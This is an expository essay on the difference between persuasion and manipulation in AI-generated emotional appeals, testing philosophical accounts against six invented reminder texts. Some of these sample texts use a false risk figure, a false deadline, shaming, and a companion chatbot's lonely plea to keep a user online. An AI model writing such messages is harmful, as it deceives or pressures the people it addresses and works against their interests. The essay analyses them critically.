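# Emotional appeals and the line between persuasion and manipulation in AI-generated content

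## Emotional appeals and the messages AI systems write

An emotional appeal is a message, or part of one, meant to change what someone believes or does by arousing a feeling. A charity makes one when it prints a photograph of a hungry child above its bank details, and so does a parent who says "I was worried sick" to a teenager who comes home at three in the morning. AI systems now write such appeals in health reminders, advertisements, political messages and the replies of companion chatbots, which are designed to keep up a personal relationship with the user.

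People accept some of these appeals and resent others. A smoker may thank a doctor whose warning scared her, but never forgive a salesman who scared her with a lie. Many cases are harder to judge. Philosophers, medical ethicists and lawyers have tried to classify them with a few terms that most people use loosely.

### Persuasion and its neighbours

Persuasion is any attempt to use communication, without force or threats, to change what someone believes or does. Talking a friend into seeing a film is persuasion. In *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, Rogiers, Noels and colleagues (2024) adopt a definition that also includes messages meant to reinforce a response, so a letter asking customers to stay with their bank would count.

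Rational persuasion uses reasons and evidence that the person can examine and reject. A mechanic attempts it by holding up a worn brake pad and explaining what it will do on a wet road. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) add in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, that it succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the listener examines it. Manipulation impairs or exploits a person's judgement instead of informing it. A friend does this by repeatedly bringing up an old favour until you feel too guilty to refuse. Philosophers have proposed several definitions of manipulation but agree on none.

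Coercion means getting someone to act by force or by a threat that leaves no acceptable alternative, as when a robber says "Your money or your life". Kiener points out in *Coercion* that the robber's victim still acts, unlike a person whom an attacker simply pushes to the floor. A threat proposes to make people worse off if they refuse, and an offer proposes to make them better off if they agree. "Worse" and "better" need a baseline, and the philosopher Robert Nozick, whose 1969 article set the terms of the modern debate, distinguished two: what normally happens and what morally ought to happen. If the baseline is what normally happens, a shop that says "buy today or pay double tomorrow" is threatening its customers when the lower price is the usual one, and making them an offer when the higher price is.

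On the traditional definition, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to hold a belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. An unmarried man who wears a wedding ring so that people will think he is married deceives them without saying anything. *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also gives cases of deceiving with true statements, such as an academic who books a hotel room as "Dr." in the hope that the staff will assume a physician's income. A message can therefore deceive even if every sentence in it is true.

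The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the term "nudge" for a change in how a choice is laid out. *A Review of Nudges* (Congiu and Moscati, 2022) explains that, by their definition, a nudge shifts behaviour predictably, forbids nothing, leaves economic incentives much as they were, and is easy and cheap to avoid. The usual example is putting fruit at eye level in a canteen, which *What Is a Nudge?* contrasts with a ban on junk food, which is not a nudge.

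### The disputed middle ground

Rational persuasion and coercion are easy to judge. Medical ethicists long used a three-way division from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, who in 1986 put persuasion by reason and argument at one end of a scale, coercion by irresistible threats at the other, and called everything in between manipulation. Ethicists usually held that rational persuasion is always permissible and coercion almost never is.

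Blumenthal-Barby (2012), in *Between Reason and Coercion*, objects that the middle category is too broad. It would count a professor as manipulating her students when she promises extra credit for attending a lecture, and a husband as manipulating his wife when he compliments her to cheer her up after a bad day. Few people would call either act manipulation, because the word implies blame. Blumenthal-Barby proposes a more neutral term, "nonargumentative influence", and distinguishes two kinds. Some influences, such as defaults and subconscious cues, bypass reasoning and often go unnoticed. Others, such as social pressure or an aroused emotion, run counter to reasoning and are usually noticeable. Most emotional appeals would fall into the second group, but Blumenthal-Barby concedes that a feeling need not oppose what a person has concluded by reasoning. This matters for emotional appeals because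 fear of something truly dangerous favors the same conclusion as the evidence.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that if one keeps the old scheme and also holds that manipulation is always wrong, then only rational persuasion is ever legitimate. This would rule out graphic pictures of what happens to people who text while driving, even though they are not obviously manipulative. It would also rule out asking a child how she would feel if someone did the same to her, or wearing a good suit to an interview. Counting appeals to emotion as a form of reasoning would avoid this conclusion, but it would leave the original problem of deciding which of those appeals are manipulative.

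Nudges raise the same difficulty without stirring strong emotion. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more readily when the surgeon gives a 90% survival rate than when she gives a 10% fatality rate. Defenders of nudges reply that she has to put it one way or the other, so she may as well choose the wording that helps. The encyclopedia answers with an analogy. A man on a packed subway car is bound to bump into other passengers, and he takes advantage of this to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. He couldn't have avoided all bumping, but that doesn't excuse this bump. The reply seems right, but it shows only that the surgeon needs a better defence, which she may have.

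The line between emotional influence and coercion is no clearer. Kiener reports a case from El Paso, where researchers fitted mirrors inside shopping carts to make shoppers more conscious of their weight while buying food. The philosopher B. Caloia argued that the mirrors are potentially coercive because the shame they can cause obese shoppers is a heavy enough burden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion uses a narrower sense of the term, which excludes disapproval and emotional manipulation by stipulation. Whether the mirrors count as coercive therefore depends on whether a painful feeling can coerce someone as a threat does.

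Part of the disagreement is about what "persuasion" means. Akbulut and colleagues class manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion, while many ethicists contrast the two. Both can be right, because the ethicists usually mean *rational* persuasion.

### How a language model writes to order

A language model is a program trained on a vast body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Given some opening text, called the prompt, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the message is complete. Further training, partly on people's ratings of its answers, teaches the model to follow instructions.

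The sender of a message can now have an AI system write it by specifying the facts to include, the reader, the length and the tone. Changing "reassuring" to "alarming" in the instructions changes the tone while keeping the same facts. The sender can put these instructions in a system prompt, which the recipient normally does not see. Akbulut and colleagues used system prompts in their experiments to give Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal in every conversation. They also told it to use particular manipulative cues, meaning recognisable moves such as an appeal to guilt, but only in some conversations.

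Writing one more version now costs almost nothing. In OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* the company set the price of its model Luna, from July 30, 2026, at $0.20 per million tokens of input and $1.20 per million tokens of output. Take a prompt of 500 tokens and a reminder of 150. The prompt costs a hundredth of a cent and the reminder about two hundredths, so a million reminders, each with its own wording, come to roughly $280. With the dearer model Terra the bill is ten times that. (Any reasoning that the model writes out first adds to it.)

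Reaching people can cost a campaign far more than generating the message. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that a persuasive political conversation costs about five cents in computing, but $3.68 in total once the campaign has paid for the advertising that brings a person to the chatbot. A health agency that already has its patients' phone numbers avoids most of the advertising cost. The company behind a companion chatbot pays none of it when the chatbot tries to persuade a user, because the user is already there.

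When message variants cost little to produce, marketers are more likely to test many of them. *The Creative Risk of AI-Powered Marketing* (Mills, 2026) describes a tool from the marketing company Braze whose AI agents experiment with message variants, delivery times and frequency. Braze, which sells the tool, claims that an agent can test more than a billion combinations at once and keeps adjusting its choices as each customer's behaviour changes, without settling on a single winner. For marketers who want to do less live testing, the marketing scholar Wreetabrata Kar presents a method in Penn State's *Q&A* (2026) that trains models on the results of a firm's past campaigns and uses them to screen new AI-written content before it is sent.

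The same economics let a sender tailor each message to one reader. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026) reports on a framework for studying this by the marketing scholars Jake Teeny and Sandra Matz. Teeny speaks of "the industrialization of influence", and expects values and preferences to be a better guide than age or sex. An advertiser who knows only that someone loves science fiction may send her a trailer full of dragons, which she can't stand. A system with access to her messages could avoid that mistake. Chat histories are a rich source of such details because many people confide in chatbots. However, readers can find a message creepy if it reveals too much knowledge about them, and according to the article, AI is for now more useful for choosing whom to advertise to than for personalising what the advertisement says.

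A chatbot can also adapt its message during a conversation. If a patient says she is afraid of what a test might find, the chatbot can calm that fear or heighten it, while a leaflet can't respond. Rogiers and colleagues list this responsiveness among the likely reasons why dialogue tends to persuade better than one-way text. How much AI messages persuade people in practice is a separate and much-studied question.

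Finally, such a message may reach only one person, whereas rivals, journalists and regulators can all see a billboard. *Artificial Influence* (2023) describes a hypothetical user who asks his virtual romantic partner what to have for dinner and gets the name of a restaurant that has paid for the mention, or who chats with it after a televised debate and comes away with new doubts about one of the candidates. The company may keep logs and the user can take a screenshot, but outsiders may never see the exchange. Because each reader may receive a different text, one person's complaint shows little about what others received.

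None of these practices is new on its own. A door-to-door salesman tailors his pitch, adjusts it to the customer's reactions and delivers it where no one else can hear, but he cannot do this with a million people in one evening, as an AI system could.

### Six texts

An invented case makes the distinctions easier to hold on to. Suppose that an AI system writes to people who are due for a cancer screening test and have not booked it. Of every 1,000 people their age, 10 will die of this cancer within ten years without screening, and 6 with it. Appointments are available all year round. The system produces five reminders:

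- (A) Plain facts: "You are due for a screening test. Of every 1,000 people your age, about 10 die of this cancer within ten years without screening, and about 6 with it. The test takes fifteen minutes. Reply to book, or to tell us you don't want it."
- (B) Accurate and vivid: the same figures, and then "These are hard deaths. By the time the pain starts, the tumour has usually spread, and the last months go by between operations, hospital beds and morphine." In the example, all of this is true.
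- (C) Exaggerated risk: "Without this test, you have a one in five chance of dying of this cancer." The true figure is one in a hundred.
- (D) Shame: "We wrote to you in March and you still haven't booked. What sort of parent takes that risk with a family at home?"
- (E) False deadline: "Book by midnight on Friday or lose your place."

A sixth text comes from a different product. The user of a companion chatbot types that she is going to bed, and it answers:

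- (F) A plea at parting: "Already? I was about to tell you something. It's so lonely here when you go."

Text A is an attempt at rational persuasion, though not a perfectly neutral one. It leaves out false alarms, for example, and *The Ethics of Manipulation* notes that even accurate information may manipulate through the choice of what to include. C and E deceive any reader who believes them. D need not contain any false statements, and it works only by arousing a feeling. B also arouses a feeling, probably a stronger one, but everything in it is true. None of the texts coerces readers in the ordinary sense, unless Caloia is right that shame can be strong enough to coerce. None is a plain nudge either, such as booking everyone an appointment that they can cancel.

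The sender matters too. The same message could come from a public health agency or from a private clinic that earns money on every test booked. Blumenthal-Barby holds that much depends on the relationship between the two sides, including what the recipient could reasonably expect and what the influencer owes them. It isn't obvious whether this makes the clinic's message more or less manipulative than the agency's. The clinic has a motive to frighten people that the agency lacks, but readers know that a clinic is selling something and may be on their guard, whereas they are likely to take the agency at its word.

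What separates fair emotional appeals from unfair ones, and does B belong with A or with C? How often do AI systems write texts like C to F, and do readers act on them? What can laws, professional codes and technical design do about unfair appeals without also suppressing warnings like B?

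## Tests for telling manipulation from persuasion

The definition of manipulation determines whether the vivid text B belongs with the plain facts of A or the false figure of C. Iago is a manipulator by most of the tests that philosophers have proposed. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, he plants a handkerchief to make Othello believe that his wife is unfaithful. The tests give different results for nagging, guilt trips and open appeals to fear, which are closer to what might appear in a reminder or a chatbot's message. Critics have found cases where a test misses manipulation and cases where it flags innocent influence.

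### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. They consider an influence covert if the target is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it.

The main argument for this test is that it separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion. People who offer you reasons want you to notice the reasons, and a robber needs you to notice the gun, but a manipulator usually does best if you don't notice the influence. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, rejects the test but grants that it makes these distinctions clearly. He also grants that it explains why people worry about online services, which know a great deal about their users and can use that knowledge without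 being noticed.

C and E are manipulation by this test, because the reader doesn't know that the figure or the deadline is false. A and B are not, since anyone can see why B describes a hard death. D isn't manipulation either, which is an awkward result because it looks so much like an attempt to shame someone into acting. F falls in between. The plea is open, but the company may have kept it because it makes people stay, and the user can't easily find that out.

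Open guilt trips are the standard counterexample to the claim that manipulation must be hidden. Klenk takes one from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, and her father, who thinks the city is too dangerous, tells her all weekend that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels so guilty that she cancels, even though she may know exactly what he is doing. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, makes the same point about nagging and peer pressure. Klenk also gives an online case, in which a moderate Republican knows that the radicals she follows on Twitter want to provoke her emotionally, and believes that the algorithm favours whatever stirs her up. She still becomes more resentful of the media and the Left.

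Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, reports that Susser and colleagues respond to such cases by saying that open influence is either coercion or persuasion, though perhaps persuasion by bad reasons. On this view, once Janice sees what her father is doing, his fear becomes one more thing for her to weigh. The reply is consistent, but it does not count most emotional pressure, including D, as manipulation, and few people would say that Janice's father simply persuaded her.

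Other writers say that manipulators hide their aim, rather than the influence itself. Radim Belohrad, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. This helps with F, where the words express loneliness but the company wants a longer session. It doesn't help with a teenager who nags for a new phone, since everyone in the house knows what he wants.

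Klenk also objects to Susser and colleagues' claim that manipulation succeeds only if the influence stays hidden. Suppose two people receive text E, and one of them knows that appointments are available all year. On this view, the sender has manipulated only the other person, despite treating both alike. Klenk finds it odd that whether the sender manipulated someone should depend on how alert that person was. He also worries that if exposing manipulation ends it, governments may prefer teaching the public to spot it over restraining the people who do it. Defenders could reply that an *attempt* to hide the influence is enough. That would resolve the case of the two readers, but not Janice's.

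### Trickery

The political theorist Robert Goodin proposed in 1980 that manipulation is deceptive influence that turns people away from what they would otherwise have chosen. Noggle offers the "Daisy" advertisement from the 1964 US presidential campaign as a counterexample. In it, a small child counts flowers just before a nuclear explosion, and a voice insinuates that Barry Goldwater is likely to start a nuclear war. People often cite the advertisement as a classic example of political manipulation, yet it is hard to find anything deceptive in its appeal to fear.

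Noggle had offered a broader account in 1996, which Werner sets out in detail. On this account, beliefs should be true and relevant to the situation, desires should match what the person believes she has reason to do, and emotions should draw her attention to what matters most. A manipulator intentionally moves someone away from these standards or keeps her from getting closer to them. Lying to people and frightening them more than the danger warrants are therefore both ways of manipulating them.

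This account is attractive because one idea covers everything Iago does. He gives Othello a false belief, and also unjustified suspicion and rage. The account also suggests why manipulation is wrong, since leading people's feelings astray looks much like lying to them. Barnhill accepts the core of the account but adds that the fault must be of a kind that typically harms the person's interests, or probably does so in the case at hand. The philosopher Claudia Mills focused instead on reasons, arguing that a manipulator knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones.

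By this test, C is manipulation for two reasons: it makes readers believe their risk is twenty times what it is, and it makes them more afraid than the true risk warrants. On Barnhill's version, C is still manipulation even if the medical test benefits a particular reader, because false beliefs about risk typically harm the people who hold them. E also creates a false belief. F probably does too, because the chatbot is unlikely to have had anything to tell, and there is nothing for the user to pity unless something in the system can be lonely. B passes as long as the fear it arouses is fitting, meaning that it matches the danger in kind and strength. Whether D passes depends on how much shame, if any, a parent ought to feel for putting off a medical test that lowers her risk of dying by four in a thousand.

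In 1996 Noggle argued that whether an appeal to shame is manipulative depends on how much shame the influencer thinks is right. He doubted that an objective standard existed, because reasonable people disagree about whether a situation calls for shame or mere regret. He also rejected the recipient's standard, because influencers who don't know it could never tell whether they were manipulating. The parallel with lying supports him, since a liar says what he believes to be false. A nurse who sincerely believes the one-in-five figure and repeats it is making a mistake, but is hardly manipulating anyone.

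Werner describes a racist school principal who speaks with elaborate condescension to a student from a group he considers inferior, in order to make her afraid. He sincerely thinks she should be afraid, so he is moving her towards what he takes to be her ideal state, and Noggle's 1996 account implies that he does not manipulate her. Werner then imagines Egon, an egoist who believes that other people are in their ideal state when they serve his interests. The account implies that Egon can never manipulate people for his own benefit. Noggle accepted a milder case of this kind, in which children do not act manipulatively when they sulk for attention they believe they are entitled to.

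One could require influencers to put themselves in the other person's place before deciding what is ideal for her. Werner argues that the account cannot include a plausible requirement of this kind without also considering whether the influencer's beliefs are valid. The objection matters for companion chatbots. If a company's managers had convinced themselves that lonely people are at their best when talking to its product, they would think the user ought to feel the pity that F arouses. An objective standard, which the philosopher Jason Hanna prefers, avoids this result but leads to endless argument about what the standard is.

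Open pressure is a problem for every version of the trickery account. Someone who threatens to sulk unless a friend comes to his party can do so without misleading her, since she may correctly believe that he will sulk. Michael Cholbi partly answers this by arguing that constant pressure wears down people's resistance until they form intentions that do not reflect their considered values, so the account can cover faulty intentions as well as faulty beliefs. This explains some nagging, but not the case of a friend who goes to the party because she has decided that an evening there is less tiresome than a week of silence.

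### Pressure short of coercion

Medical ethicists long used a three-way scale from Faden, Beauchamp and King, who treat manipulation as pressure that stops short of coercion. In their example, a physician lets a patient know that she will be upset if he doesn't take a drug. He isn't convinced that he needs it, but he feels intimidated and wants to stay on good terms with her, so he agrees. Refusing would have been awkward but not overwhelmingly difficult. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver put the upper limit of manipulation at incentives so strong that no rational person could reasonably be expected to resist them.

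The argument for the view is that pressure increases along their scale, and nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail fit well in the middle. By this test, D, E and F are manipulation. D and F attach a painful feeling to saying no, and E threatens the reader with the loss of her place. C is not manipulation by this test, because its sender attaches no penalty to refusing; the reader acts because she believes she is in great danger.

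Iago plants the handkerchief without pressing Othello to do anything, so he is a counterexample to the claim that all manipulation involves pressure. Most defenders of the pressure account have a good answer, which is that they never made that claim. They hold that pressure is enough to make an influence manipulative, and that manipulation also takes other forms.

A harder problem is that plenty of pressure seems harmless. A running partner who says "I'll be there at six, don't leave me standing in the rain" makes it awkward to stay in bed, and most people would thank her for it. The philosopher Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978 that pressure is manipulative only when the manipulator plays on a supposed weakness that he expects will keep the target from resisting. By this test, the running partner would not be manipulating her friend, at least if she believes her friend could easily refuse. D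 would still be manipulative, because its sender expects that a parent can't shrug off an accusation about her children.

### Attempts at a single account

Rudinow's final definition says that manipulation is influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. Some writers on AI also combine several criteria. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, reports that Kenton and colleagues, who study the safety of language-based AI systems, count bypassing reason, trickery and pressure all as manipulation. They reason that a system is safer the more of these it avoids, but they concede that their definition may be too wide. Klenk objects that such a list wrongly flags everything that any item on it wrongly flags, and that different items need different remedies, since a disclaimer may deal with hidden influence but not with pressure. The second objection is true but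 minor, because one definition can cover problems with different remedies, just as a building code can cover both fire and flood. However, a definition that joins different criteria with an "or" does not explain why people use one word for such different things.

Noggle's "mistake account" of 2025 is one answer. Trickery leads people to a mistaken belief or feeling. Pressure, he now argues, leads them to a mistaken choice, because it works through akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgement. For example, a reader of D might think about the test and still believe it isn't worth having, but book it because she can't bear the accusation.

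The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether pressure always works through akrasia, or acting against one's better judgment, and there are reasons to doubt that it does. A father might buy his nagging son an ice cream because ten minutes of quiet are worth the price to him. He has made no mistake, but the boy still nagged him into it. One could reply that the boy was bargaining, not manipulating, but then a good deal of nagging would count as bargaining.

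Massimo Renzo, also writing in 2025, argues that a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to the reasons she has for acting, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. The second possibility matters for health messages, since the reader whom C frightens into booking may be doing something sensible because of a false number. Renzo also denies that manipulation bypasses reason. Iago, for example, needs Othello to draw a conclusion from the handkerchief.

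Renzo's account gives a clear result for C and E but not for D, because it doesn't specify which reasons count. If moral reasons count, D may point its reader towards a real one, her children's need for her. If only her own interests count, D distracts her from the question she ought to be asking.

Shlomo Cohen (2025) doubts that any single feature identifies manipulation. He treats it as a cluster concept, which applies more or less strongly depending on how many of a set of features a case has and to what degree. No feature is indispensable, and the concept has no sharp boundary. He argues that to see something as manipulation is to see someone operating a person like a mechanism. The features that invite this comparison include an intention to influence in that way, getting into the target's head, exploiting psychological vulnerabilities, lack of transparency, unwanted effects on the target,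 and a departure from what one would expect in the situation.

By this measure, A has almost none of the features. B has one or two, since it intrudes on the reader's thoughts and may upset her. D exploits a vulnerability and is not what people expect from a health service. E relies on a lie, and F has most of the features if the company designed it to keep people online. The measure ranks the cases in an order that matches intuition rather well, but it gives no cut-off.

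Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, suggest that the concept of manipulation can be useful without a precise cut-off. They adapt a comparison with mountains, which geologists study even though nobody can say exactly where hills end and mountains begin. But they add that if cases of manipulation share no feature, no single reason can explain what is morally wrong with all of them. Barnhill has suggested working without a definition by asking which feature of an influence provokes the complaint and whether that feature is objectionable. Cass Sunstein thinks an approximate definition is enough for his proposed legal right against manipulation.

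### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

When a clinic instructs a language model to write something alarming, the clinic intends the alarm and the model is its tool. The hard cases are those where nobody asked for the pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries different content and notifications and keeps whichever increase a targeted behaviour, such as staying on a platform. It could easily settle on things that people would call manipulation if a person had chosen them. F might arise this way, without anyone at the company having thought of a lonely goodbye.

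Most philosophers have assumed that manipulation needs an intention. Jongepier and Klenk report Marcia Baron's argument that it would be strange to apologise to someone for having manipulated her without realising it. But the intention may not have to be conscious. Kate Manne describes a woman, Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and this seems to be why she gives them, although she has no conscious wish to cause guilt.

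Some philosophers drop the requirement altogether. Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken and colleagues, in a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's collection *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, begin with Barnhill's definition, which mentions only what happens to the target. Taken alone, that definition is too broad. If Jane, who is superstitious about cracks in the pavement, mistakes a streak of mud for one, the mud gives her a false belief and a needless fright, but it doesn't manipulate her. Pepp and colleagues therefore add the condition that an influence is manipulation only if the behaviour or feature behind it occurs partly *because* it tends to have that influence. The mud fails this condition because its tendency to frighten people doesn't explain why it looks like a crack. Facebook's advertising system meets it, since the system shows a user a particular advertisement because that user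 is likely to respond to it. F would also meet the condition if the plea stayed in the product because pleas keep users talking.

Pepp and colleagues are not sure that this is what people currently mean by "manipulation". They recommend this usage because it would help regulators find systematic sources of bad influence without proving what anyone was thinking. An investigator would still need to find out why a chatbot pleads, but could look for the answer in training records and test results.

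A more cautious view is that machines manipulate only in a looser sense, just as people say a thermometer "tells" them the temperature without thinking it has a mind. Sven Nyholm speaks of "manipulation-like" influences. Pepp and colleagues explain that talk of machines manipulating people could be useful even if it is strictly false, because it lets people criticise the developers and think about regulation. The distinction seems to make little difference to a user whom F keeps up until two in the morning. It might matter in court, though, if the law forbids manipulation and the defendant argues that the influence was only manipulation-like.

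In another chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's collection, Massimiliano Cappuccio, Constantine Sandis and Austin Wyatt warn against making a scapegoat of the technology. They agree that manipulation on social media can emerge from the interaction of users and algorithms without anyone planning it. But they compare an AI system to a waiter who hands over the only menu and steers the diner's choice. If the fish is bad, we should hold the cook or whoever bought it responsible. The comparison fits a feed that passes on other people's posts better than it fits a companion chatbot, which composes the message itself.

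On Klenk's definition, someone acts manipulatively if they aim to get a person to do, think or feel something by some method, and disregard whether the method reveals to that person any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it. A manipulator in this sense uses whatever works, which can include telling the truth, and need not want to mislead anyone.

In his later article on generative AI, Klenk imagines a digital health assistant that looks at a user's purchases and writes, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal." He doubts that anyone can tell from words alone whether a message is manipulative, since "You promised to give it to me!" may be a guilt trip or a fair reminder. His test is why that message appeared rather than another. Some website tools try out several designs and automatically install the one that sells most. A site owner who uses such a tool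 may end up with a dark pattern (an interface that steers users into choices they would not otherwise make) without meaning to trick anybody. Noggle's 1996 account requires an intention to lead someone astray, so it has trouble with this case. Klenk's account doesn't require that intention, and he suggests applying it to the system itself by looking at what a message is for. A "watch next video" button is manipulative if its function is to keep people watching rather than to show them a reason to watch.

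An obvious objection is that this definition covers far too much. A clinic that tests a hundred reminders and sends whichever gets the most bookings would be acting manipulatively, even if the winner were text A, word for word. So would parents who distract a toddler with a biscuit. Klenk accepts the point about parents because his definition does not require manipulation to be wrong, and he suspects that such manipulation is often permissible. But this means that calling something "manipulative" no longer implies that anything is wrong with it. The definition does exclude a rock, which is as indifferent to people's reasons as any chatbot, because a rock has no goal and so fails the first half of the definition.

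The remaining option is to trace the fault to the designer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that an algorithm might count as manipulative because its designer did not take enough care to keep it from influencing users in manipulative ways. This test is practical because it identifies someone who can be blamed. But it cannot stand alone, because we must already know which kinds of influence are manipulative to say what the designer should have prevented. It also means that the same plea, sent to the same user, would be manipulation only if the company had been careless. A company's care seems a better measure of how much to blame it than of whether the user was manipulated.

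Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, separates the question of whether somebody manipulates from the question of whether somebody has been manipulated. He argues that people's behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way, whoever or whatever caused the injustice. Othello would have a complaint about how Iago led him to believe his wife was unfaithful even if she had been, and even if Iago had been a machine. A user who stays because F misled her could make the same complaint. The view depends on a theory of what people are entitled to, which may be no easier to supply than a theory of intention.

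The condition that Pepp and colleagues add seems the most useful of these proposals for emotional messages from AI systems. It excludes accidents, does not require settling whether machines have minds, and works with any account of what the bad influence is. Klenk's functional reading leads to much the same question of why this message, out of all the possible ones, reached the user.

### The verdicts compared

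The table is based on the assumptions that the senders of C and E know that what they write is false, that the chatbot does not feel lonely, and that the company kept the plea because it works.

| Account | A: plain facts | B: vivid and true | C: false risk | D: shame | E: false deadline | F: plea at parting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | In part |
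| Trickery | No | No, if the fear fits | Yes | If the shame is excessive | Yes | Yes |
| Pressure | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mistake | No | No, if the fear fits | Yes | If the reader errs in feeling or choice | Yes | Yes |
| Interference with reasons | No | No, if the fear fits | Yes | Depends which reasons count | Yes | Yes |
| Cluster concept | Hardly | Slightly | Strongly | Fairly strongly | Strongly | Strongly |
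| Indifference | Depends why the sender chose it | Depends why the sender chose it | Yes | Depends why the sender chose it | Yes | Yes |

E is manipulation on every account, and C is on all but one. B is much closer to A than to C, provided the fear is proportionate to the danger and the sender chose the text to inform people. The accounts differ most on D, where the reader can see everything and there may be nothing false.

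### What makes manipulation wrong

Few philosophers think that manipulation is always wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she hid a bomb. One can say that the manipulation was still *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it counted against what he did but the lives saved outweighed it, or that it wasn't wrong at all. Baron combines these views by proposing a presumption against manipulation that some situations cancel and others only outweigh. A film that plays on its audience's feelings, for instance, needs no excuse. Cohen goes further and denies that manipulation is even typically bad, since people constantly use it in small ways to calm each other's insecurities and smooth over awkward moments.

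Harm makes manipulation worse, but it can't be all that is wrong with it. Manipulators often hurt people, financially or otherwise, and in those cases harm is the plainest explanation of the wrong. But text C may do more good than harm. On the invented figures, it would prevent an average of one death for every 250 people it brought in. Many would still say that using it wronged its readers, including the one whose life it saved.

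Susser and colleagues hold that the deeper harm of manipulation is to autonomy, people's ability to run their own lives. C uses a made-up number to settle a decision that belongs to the reader. Sarah Buss argues that manipulation doesn't take away the target's choice and usually depends on the target making one. She adds that people can value their autonomy without wanting a life free of manipulation, and points to courtship, which involves a good deal of it. Defenders of the autonomy objection can answer that false beliefs and heavy pressure make it harder for people to achieve their chosen ends, which is a loss of autonomy in one reasonable sense.

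A harder case is a friend who manipulates a woman into keeping her own resolution to leave an abusive partner. He seems to support her autonomy, yet it would have been better to help her another way. One could say that he briefly undermines her autonomy to protect it in the long run. That explains the unease about his method, but only for people who think that a short-term loss of autonomy can be weighed against a long-term gain.

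In another tradition, which goes back to Kant, to manipulate a person is to treat them as a thing. Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator sees reasons as "causal levers" and will use a bad reason as readily as a good one. This description fits a system that selects messages by their results well. But a Kantian who demands that people influence each other only by unemotional argument would have to condemn text B and most of ordinary friendship. Renzo's version avoids this problem because it defines manipulation as turning people's own capacity to act for reasons against them and making it serve the manipulator's ends. He applies this even to someone who manipulates you for your own good, since that person still imposes an end on you instead of leaving you free to pursue your own.

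Other philosophers focus on the relationship between the people involved. Patricia Greenspan holds that wrongful manipulation breaks the terms on which two people deal with each other, which vary between relationships. This would make F worse than a similar plea from a shop, because a companion chatbot invites its user to rely on it as a friend. On Noggle's simpler mistake account, manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad. Critics reply that people feel violated when they discover that someone has manipulated them, but not when they discover an ordinary mistake.

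Sophie Gibert (2023) argues that manipulation is never wrong *as manipulation*; when it is wrong, it is because it infringes some other right the person has. C and E fit this view well, since one can object to both simply because they deceive. If she is right, a legislature could protect people from false risks and false deadlines without defining manipulation. Her critics ask whether she can name, for every clear case, a right that there is independent reason to believe in. D is the difficult case, because unless people have a right against strangers trying to shame them, or at least trying to shame them about their children, Gibert has to say that D does not wrong its reader.

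## When an appeal to emotion gives a good reason

Text B, which gives true figures and describes operations and morphine, passes several of the tests, provided that the fear it arouses fits the danger. That condition makes sense only if a fear, like a belief, can be right or wrong about something. People who see feelings as opposed to reasons doubt this, and they consider B at best a well-meant way of bypassing the reader's judgement.

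### The argument from accurate feelings

The case for the other side has five steps:

1. An emotion presents its object in a certain light. Someone who fears a dog takes it to be dangerous, someone angry at her landlord takes him to have wronged her, and someone who grieves takes a person to be lost.
2. The emotion can be accurate or inaccurate, since the dog may be vicious or merely loud.
3. People can have good or bad grounds for it. Bared teeth are good grounds for fearing a dog, but a nightmare about dogs is not.
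4. People with good grounds for taking something to be dangerous, wrong or lost also have good grounds for what follows from that, such as crossing the road.
5. So a speaker who arouses an accurate emotion by showing people good grounds for it gives them a good reason.

Aristotle's *Rhetoric* lists three kinds of "proof" that a speech can provide: the speaker's character, the argument itself, and the state of mind the speech puts the listener in. Dow (2019) argues in *The Persuasive Use of Emotions* that by "proof" Aristotle meant proper grounds for being convinced. Aristotle's practical advice supports this reading. A speaker who wants to make an audience angry must know what state angry people are in, whom they get angry at and on what grounds, and must then show that his opponent is that sort of person and has done that sort of thing. To calm them, he can show that the person they are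 angry at acted involuntarily or is extremely distressed about what he did.

Dow's main example is Sojourner Truth's speech to a women's convention in Akron, Ohio, in 1851. She told her listeners that she had ploughed, reaped and husked, and could do as much work as any man. Those facts are grounds for admiration, and admiration for people who get so much less than men is grounds for indignation. Indignation in turn supports the conclusion that nobody should oppose votes for women. Each feeling follows from what came before it and serves as a premise for what comes next. Dow grants that reflection alone can't establish whether audiences reason this way.

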